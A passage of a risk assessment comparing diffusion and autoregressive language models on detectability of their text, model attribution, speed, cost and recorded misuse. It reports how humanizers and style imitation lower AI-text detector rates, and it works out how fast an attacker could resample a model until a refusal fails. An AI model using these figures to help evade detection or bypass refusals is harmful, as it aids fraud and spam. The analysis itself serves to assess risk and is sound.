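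When LLaDA rephrased an abstract, its text had almost the same perplexity as the human original, while LLaMA's had less than half as much. The claim that diffusion text escapes detection is based on this result. But when the models wrote from a title, LLaDA's text had lower perplexity than LLaMA's and the least variation in sentence length (burstiness), so both measures would make it easier to flag. Tarım and Onan nevertheless describe LLaDA's burstiness on this task as closer to the human pattern and call its output "doubly stealthy". Their own figures contradict this, with burstiness of 0.184 for LLaDA, 0.307 for LLaMA and 0.334 for the human text.

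The claim about burstiness also fails for rephrasing. LLaDA's rephrasings have a burstiness of 0.251, close to LLaMA's 0.244 and well below the human figure. The paper lists the differences between human text and LLaDA's rephrasings as not statistically significant. That is plausible for perplexity, but the gap in burstiness is about 12 times its standard error, too large to be chance.

### What the study measured and what it inferred

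The paper's abstract refers to "high false-negative rates", meaning that detectors miss much of LLaDA's text. In the introduction, Tarım and Onan say this rate rose sharply in preliminary experiments, but they don't report it. They used the measurements as proxies "rather than running existing detectors directly". The rise in missed detections is therefore inferred from these proxies, and the only direct evidence for it is preliminary results that nobody else can check.

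The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of what a detector based only on perplexity would do. If the scores follow a log-normal distribution (a skewed bell curve with a long right tail) and the threshold is set to flag 5% of the human abstracts, the detector would flag texts with a perplexity below about 24.

| Task | LLaMA texts caught | LLaDA texts caught |
|---|---|---|
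| Rephrasing | about 87% | about 4% |
| Writing from a title | about 49% | about 80% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed distribution, but the reversal does not. Moving the threshold wouldn't make the detector work on LLaDA's rephrasings, because a threshold high enough to catch half of them would also flag more than half of the human abstracts.

Commercial detectors are far better than such a simple rule. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on recent autoregressive text using AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one, where guessing scores 50%. Plain likelihood, which carries the same information as perplexity, scored 43%, 56% and 76% on three benchmarks. Epoch AI found that GPTZero missed only 2 of 297 passages from current autoregressive models given a plain prompt. The tests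 used different texts, but the contrast suggests that GPTZero doesn't depend on low perplexity alone, so it might recognise LLaDA's rephrasings by other features.

### Method, model or unfamiliar text

The reversal between tasks is hard to explain by the generation method, which was the same in both. A likelier cause is that LLaDA copied much of the human wording when rephrasing, which may have given its text human-like perplexity. BLEU, a measure of shared phrases that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.249 between LLaDA's rephrasings and the originals but only 0.039 for LLaMA's, barely above the roughly 0.03 that both models scored when given only the title. LLaDA edited the human text fairly lightly, while LLaMA replaced most of the wording.

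Research on autoregressive models supports this reading. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that classifiers based on features such as vocabulary and word frequency reached at least 92% accuracy on AI-written text in every domain tested, whereas AI editing left no consistent trace. It is also debatable whether a detector should flag a lightly edited human abstract. Tang and colleagues distinguish the origin of a draft from the origin of its final wording, and LLaDA's rephrasings are human by the first standard.

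The number of sampling steps also affects perplexity. In *UNIFUSION* (2026), text from a small diffusion model had a perplexity of 144 at 16 steps and 98 at 256 steps. Text from another model had a perplexity of 494 at 16 steps, but it resembled noise. Released diffusion models usually fill in many tokens per step, so their text might be less predictable than LLaDA's was at one token per step. Some of that unpredictability would come from errors, which a reader might notice even if a detector missed them.

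Vicentino's matched pair of small models allows a cleaner comparison of the two methods, although it included no detectors. Apart from their openings, the two models' stories had similar statistics. Of all two-token sequences, 29.7% were distinct in the diffusion model's stories and 27.5% in the autoregressive model's. Overlap between stories was 0.334 for the diffusion model and 0.341 for the autoregressive model. These figures give little sign that diffusion strongly affects word choice in general, but they describe collections of children's stories, and a detector has to judge one text at a time.

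There is even less evidence on flow-based models. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) compared text from flow-based and other generators with real web text and found that every generator's output was less diverse. Settings that lowered perplexity made the output more uniform. Large samples of text from flow-based models therefore differ from human text, but this doesn't show that a detector could recognise a single essay.

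Autoregressive text can look just as human to detectors. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Llama-3-8B the first sentence of each of 256 human passages and scored the continuations with GPTZero and Pangram. GPTZero's average probability of human authorship was 96.7% for the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and 30.3% for the instruction-tuned version. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%. Both versions write from left to right, so the detectors can't have been responding to that order alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that detectors mainly pick up the effects of instruction tuning and of the surrounding text.

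Text from two closely related autoregressive models can also differ from human writing in opposite directions. Using the same scorer, Tang and colleagues found that plain likelihood gave an AUROC of 78% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 3% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. At 3%, the scorer nearly always rated the model's text as less predictable than human writing, a larger departure than LLaDA's rephrasings showed.

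Trained classifiers also vary in accuracy on text from models that were not in their training data. The detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) was 92% accurate on text from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 89% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69% on GPT-5, none of which were in its training data. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) likewise found that the share of missed texts varied widely between unfamiliar models.

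On this evidence, the human-like scores in the rephrasing task probably come more from LLaDA's light editing and the weakness of perplexity as a signal than from diffusion, though diffusion may have some effect of its own. There appears to be no published test of a working detector on text from LLaDA, DiffusionGemma, Mercury or any flow-based model, apart from the preliminary experiments that Tarım and Onan mention. No one seems to have published a detector trained on such text either, though Tarım and Onan listed one among their plans.

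### Compared with disguised autoregressive text

Detectors now catch nearly all undisguised text from leading autoregressive models. Epoch AI tested detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages and on passages of about 500 words from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were given either a plain prompt or five passages by a particular author with an instruction to imitate the style.

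| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain prompt: missed | Imitation: missed | Imitation of scientific writing: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific imitations, missing 16 of 33. Tarım and Onan also used scientific writing, so a high miss rate on abstracts would not by itself suggest that diffusion was the cause.

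"Humanizers", programs that reword AI text to make it look human, make detection harder still. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces results in which they cut GPTZero's detection rate from 95.6% to 34.5%, and that of Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, from 94.4% to 29.7%. The rate for Pangram's ordinary detector fell from 100% to 73.1%, but a version trained on humanized text still caught 93.7%. These versions are older than the ones Epoch AI tested.

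New methods recover only part of the loss. Tang and colleagues built a detector that measures how much each token's probability rises when the scorer sees all the preceding text instead of one token. It reached an average AUROC of 95% on unedited text. It scored 77% at telling AI-edited human drafts from humanized AI drafts, compared with 61% for the best older method.

A diffusion model would therefore give little extra help to someone determined to avoid detection. It could matter more when people make no effort to hide their use of AI, such as when a student pastes in a chatbot's answer. Detectors miss at most about 1% of such text from autoregressive models, so a miss rate of even 10% on plainly prompted diffusion text would be a large increase. A test with about 300 passages, the size Epoch AI used, would be enough to detect that increase. If detectors did miss more diffusion text, Pangram's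 improvement on humanized text suggests that training them on examples of diffusion text could remove much of the difference.

### Which model wrote it

Attribution goes further than detection by trying to identify which model wrote a text. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) trained a simple classifier on answers that eight models from different families gave to 799 prompts. The classifier identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It reached 80% using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters. Accuracy fell to 56% after another model paraphrased the answers and the researchers removed formatting and punctuation. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

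None of the eight families was a diffusion model. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list, so it would assign a text from LLaDA to one of them. The approach doesn't depend on left-to-right writing, though, and a developer could add a diffusion model to the list by collecting examples of its output.

The record of how a diffusion model's draft developed also provides evidence that autoregressive models lack. In *Every Step Counts*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this record to tell LLaDA's answers from Dream's. At each step, they noted whether a new token raised or lowered the model's confidence in the tokens already in place. They built a statistical profile of each model from these records and matched new answers to the profiles. When both models were trained further on the same data, the method reached an AUROC of 99.95% on mathematics and 98.9% on code, compared with about 70%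 on both for perplexity. For two models trained in the same way from the same starting point, the method's AUROC fell to 82% on mathematics and 65% on code.

A provider that stores these records could use them to check which of its models produced an answer. Teachers and editors cannot use the method because they have only the finished text.

Attribution could also help show how much the generation method matters. Researchers could take a classifier that recognises Gemma 4's text and run it on text from both modes of DiffusionGemma. If it labelled both as Gemma 4, the traces would come mostly from shared training, and detectors built for autoregressive text would have a good chance of working on diffusion text too. If it recognised only text from the autoregressive mode, the difference would most likely come from the order in which the text was written.

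## Speed, cost and use of released diffusion models

Faster generation makes misuse cheaper or more effective only if chip time was a significant cost or delays hurt the scheme. Delay matters little to a spammer who can leave a computer writing a million messages overnight, but it can hurt a swindler whose target is waiting for a reply in a live conversation.

### Output from one chip

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares speeds on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, with a single user. Multiplying these speeds by 3,600 gives the output per hour. Dividing the average answer length by the speed gives the approximate time per answer.

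| Model and mode | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Average answer, with reasoning | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion | 1,479 | 5.3 million | 4,001 tokens | 2.7 seconds |
| Gemma 4, drafting several tokens ahead | 303 | 1.1 million | 7,207 tokens | 24 seconds |
| DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | 204 | 0.73 million | 5,184 tokens | 25 seconds |

DiffusionGemma generates tokens 4.9 times as fast as Gemma 4 with drafting. Its answers are also shorter, so it finishes an answer nearly 9 times as fast. Switching DiffusionGemma from autoregressive to diffusion mode, with the same parameters, makes it 7.3 times as fast. But the 4.9 figure is more relevant to marginal risk, because anyone choosing between the two models can use Gemma 4 with drafting.

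These are averages over seven tests of mathematics, science and programming, and the advantage may be smaller for the kind of text a spammer wants. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, DiffusionGemma produced only 732 tokens a second with reasoning switched off. Its answers averaged 239 tokens, about the length of a short email. At that speed, it would write about 11,000 answers of that length an hour, compared with about 4,600 for Gemma 4 at its usual 303 tokens a second.

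Part of the reason is that DiffusionGemma processes all 256 positions of a canvas even when the answer fills only some of them. It also tends to need more denoising steps for ordinary prose than for structured text such as code. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the model reached 1,966 tokens a second on school mathematics problems with answers of about 300 tokens.

### Why the advantage disappears on a busy server

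An autoregressive model that serves one user leaves most of the chip's computing power idle. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the calculations themselves. DiffusionGemma puts the idle power to work. One of its steps takes about 2.8 times as long as one of Gemma 4's, but it yields about 20 finished tokens on average, so

speed-up ≈ 19.74 / 2.77 ≈ 7.1

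This is close to the measured difference between DiffusionGemma's two modes. But diffusion requires more calculation. The network processes about 13 positions for every token in the final text (256 positions in a canvas divided by 19.74 finished tokens per pass), while an autoregressive model without drafting processes one.

A busy service can also keep the chip occupied by batching, which means using each fetch of the parameters to produce the next token in many users' answers at once. That leaves little idle computing power for DiffusionGemma to use, and its extra calculations start to slow it down.

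In the DiffusionGemma Team's tests, DiffusionGemma answered each user faster and produced more text in total than an autoregressive model when there were fewer than about 32 simultaneous requests. Above that number, it no longer had both advantages. In *DiffusionGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) warn that it can cost more to run than an autoregressive model on a busy cloud service.

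The figure of 32 could change, because the team had not tuned its software for large batches and measured only requests with 4,096 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. Longer inputs might favour diffusion models, which read the stored context from memory less often for each token they produce.

### Bulk text

Nobody seems to have measured what these figures mean for misuse, so the following is inference. Someone ordering spam, fake reviews or mass-produced propaganda can submit thousands of requests together and has no reason to care which finishes first, so what matters is tokens per dollar. Above about 32 simultaneous requests, the autoregressive model produces more tokens per dollar. DiffusionGemma is therefore unlikely to make large-scale spam cheaper to write.

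If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, someone who runs one request at a time would pay about $0.56 per million tokens with DiffusionGemma and $2.75 with Gemma 4. They could also save money without DiffusionGemma by batching their requests or buying text from a commercial service that already batches requests.

Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* lists the standard price of Mercury 3, the company's latest diffusion model, as $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, with both halved at launch. Hiner (2026) reports in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that the launch price for input is the same as for GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two fast, low-cost autoregressive models, and that the launch price for output is 35% lower, which implies that theirs is about $0.54 per million tokens. At its standard price, Mercury 3 would cost twice as much as these models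 for input and about 30% more for output, although Inception's chief executive told Hiner that the company may be able to keep the launch price.

Generating a million messages of 200 tokens each would cost $70 with Mercury 3 at the launch price, $140 at the standard price and about $108 with either competitor. Saving $38 at the launch price is unlikely to change a spammer's plans, because a spammer also has to obtain a million addresses, send the messages and get them past filters. Inception's offer of 100 million free tokens to new users of its API would save more, but a company selling any kind of model could make the same offer.

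A real saving is more plausible for a small operator who wants to keep everything on a home computer, where no provider can see it. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag report more than 700 tokens a second, or 2.5 million an hour, on an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. This card has less memory than an H100 for handling many requests at once, so Gemma 4 may gain less from batching on it. But even a tenth of the reported speed would produce more than 1,200 messages of 200 tokens an hour, so many small operators would have no use for the extra speed.

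### Conversation and agents

Delay matters more when a person or another program is waiting, and batching can't remove it. In conversation, though, generation speed is rarely the problem, because people speak at three or four tokens a second and existing models write far faster. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5*, a profile by a company that measures AI models, gives a median of 109 tokens a second for comparable models. At that rate, a model generates a spoken reply of 60 tokens in about half a second.

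Speed makes a noticeable difference when the model reasons before it replies. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the median model would leave a silence of about 9 seconds. Mercury 2.5, which Artificial Analysis measured at 770 tokens a second, would take 1.3 seconds. A scammer could use a model that reasons before each reply without pausing long enough to arouse suspicion. This is probably the clearest way diffusion could make an existing kind of fraud more harmful, but it matters only if reasoning makes the model noticeably more persuasive.

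Legitimate customers already pay for this combination of speed and reasoning. Inception lists voice and chat support, tutoring, search and web browsing among the early uses of Mercury 3. Octen AI, which builds search for smart glasses, says an answer that takes five seconds "feels broken" on the glasses. Its median response time with Mercury 3 was 2.2 seconds, including 0.9 seconds for the model. These customer statements show which uses benefit from speed, although Inception chose them to promote its product.

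Agents, which carry out tasks by calling a model many times in a row, gain more from speed because the delays add up. Suppose an agent that looks for weaknesses in websites takes 50 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each. Generating the text would take 165 seconds with Gemma 4 and 34 seconds with DiffusionGemma. If the agent also waits two seconds per step for a page to load, the totals are 265 and 134 seconds, so writing about five times as fast only halves the total time. An attacker can test many sites by running agents in parallel, and then the cost per token matters again. Speed helps most when a single task is urgent, such as exploiting a flaw before the site's owner repairs it.

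Faster models can also help defenders. A platform has to check messages before it delivers them, and a bank may have only seconds to stop a suspicious payment. Inception sells a related model, Mercury Decide, for classifying large numbers of items. It is unknown whether faster models help attackers or defenders more.

### What a misuser would give up

The table compares DiffusionGemma's task scores with those of Gemma 4 and Mercury 2, an earlier Inception model run at its higher reasoning setting. All scores are percentages. The averages for tasks with tools come from Google's model card, and the other scores come from the DiffusionGemma Team.

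| Test | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.2 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 69.1 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 69.1 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| BigBench Extra Hard, varied reasoning | 47.6 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| Natural2Code, programming (private test) | 94.0 | 96.3 | 79.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 97.4 | 98.7 | 97.0 |
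| Tau2, customer service with tools | 56.2 | 68.2 | not reported |

DiffusionGemma comes closest to Gemma 4 on easier tasks. Someone who used it to write plausible messages in a given format would lose very little quality, but would also gain little, because such messages are easy to generate in batches. The loss would be much larger for someone who wanted help with difficult science or a long series of actions. On AIME 2026, DiffusionGemma fails 31% of the problems and Gemma 4 fails 12%.

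Retrying can make up for some of this. If DiffusionGemma completes 56.2% of the customer-service tasks on the first attempt and a second attempt is independent of the first, at least one of the two will succeed 81% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Two attempts may still take less time than one by Gemma 4. But the user must be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy when a program is meant to break into a test computer. A scammer may not get a second attempt if the first makes the victim suspicious.

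An attacker can also repeat a harmful request until the model complies. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, the attacker needs 35 attempts for an even chance of getting a harmful answer. Those attempts would take about 19 seconds with DiffusionGemma and about three and a half minutes with Gemma 4, at each model's average response length without reasoning. Neither wait is long enough to deter an attacker, so the refusal rate matters far more here than speed.

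Mercury 2, a diffusion model, scored higher than Gemma 4 in competition mathematics and on LiveCodeBench, at about 600 tokens a second. Its low score on Natural2Code might mean that its public results overstate its ability, since Google keeps those problems private and no outside model should have seen them in training. But the evidence for this is mixed, because on HiddenMath, Google's other private test, Mercury 2 scored 82.7, between DiffusionGemma's 80.6 and Gemma 4's 87.2.

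The gap has narrowed further since then. Inception reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times as fast. Constantin reports that Mercury 3 can take in a million tokens, up from 260,000 for the previous version. A user of small commercial models may therefore lose nothing by switching to a diffusion model. Hiner places Mercury 3 level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's low- and mid-tier models, so someone who needs the most capable model would still choose an autoregressive one.

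### How widely people use them

DiffusionGemma is easy to obtain and modify. Google released it in June 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and changes to the model. The compressed version for home computers fits in 18 gigabytes of graphics memory. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag caution that users may not get the same speed-up on Apple's Macs, which have less computing power relative to their memory speed.

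Several widely used programs can run the model, and at least three sets of tools, from Google, NVIDIA and the company Unsloth, support further training. The DiffusionGemma Team trained its added parameters on two A100 data-centre chips, which anyone can rent. Outside developers adapted the model for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports within weeks of its release.

In late August 2026, the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, showed 1,952,156 downloads in the previous month. That is a sign of serious interest, but it isn't a count of users, because one developer may download the model many times and automated systems may fetch a new copy whenever they start. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone used the model more than once. Google itself recommends Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

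Inception has given more direct, though less precise, figures on Mercury's customers. When it launched Mercury 2.5 in September 2026, it said that thousands of developers had built products with Mercury 2, dozens of large organisations had put it into service, and usage had grown more than tenfold since launch. Mercury 3 is available through Inception and three other platforms and works with software written for OpenAI's interface, so both honest and dishonest customers can easily switch to it from an autoregressive model. But Inception can see requests on its own servers and block an account, which Google can't do for a copy of DiffusionGemma on somebody's computer.

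### Records of misuse

A brief search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no reports of anyone misusing a diffusion language model. A more thorough search might find a case, because this one did not include incident databases or AI companies' threat reports, such as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools.

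Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence of safety, because no provider sees the requests when people run a model on their own computers. Many people also want models that don't refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 that were labeled as having their safeguards removed. Hugging Face took down one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

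Victims and investigators usually have only the finished text, such as a phishing email, without the name of the model that generated it. An incident report may therefore record that a criminal used AI, but not which model or how it generated the text.

Diffusion models are also new and probably account for a small share of all language model use. Suppose the share is 1%, and investigators have identified the model in 50 cases of misuse. If people misused diffusion models at the same rate per use as other models, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 50 cases involved one. At three times that rate, the chance would be 22%. Finding no cases would therefore be only weak evidence against a tripled rate.

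Even a confirmed case of a criminal using a diffusion model would not show that these models add risk, because an autoregressive model might have worked just as well. Evidence of marginal risk would have to show that the speed mattered, for example in a live fraud that depended on quick, reasoned replies, or that the criminal had first tried an autoregressive model and been refused. Inception could provide better evidence by publishing the share of accounts it blocks for abuse and the reasons, in a form comparable with figures from providers of autoregressive models.
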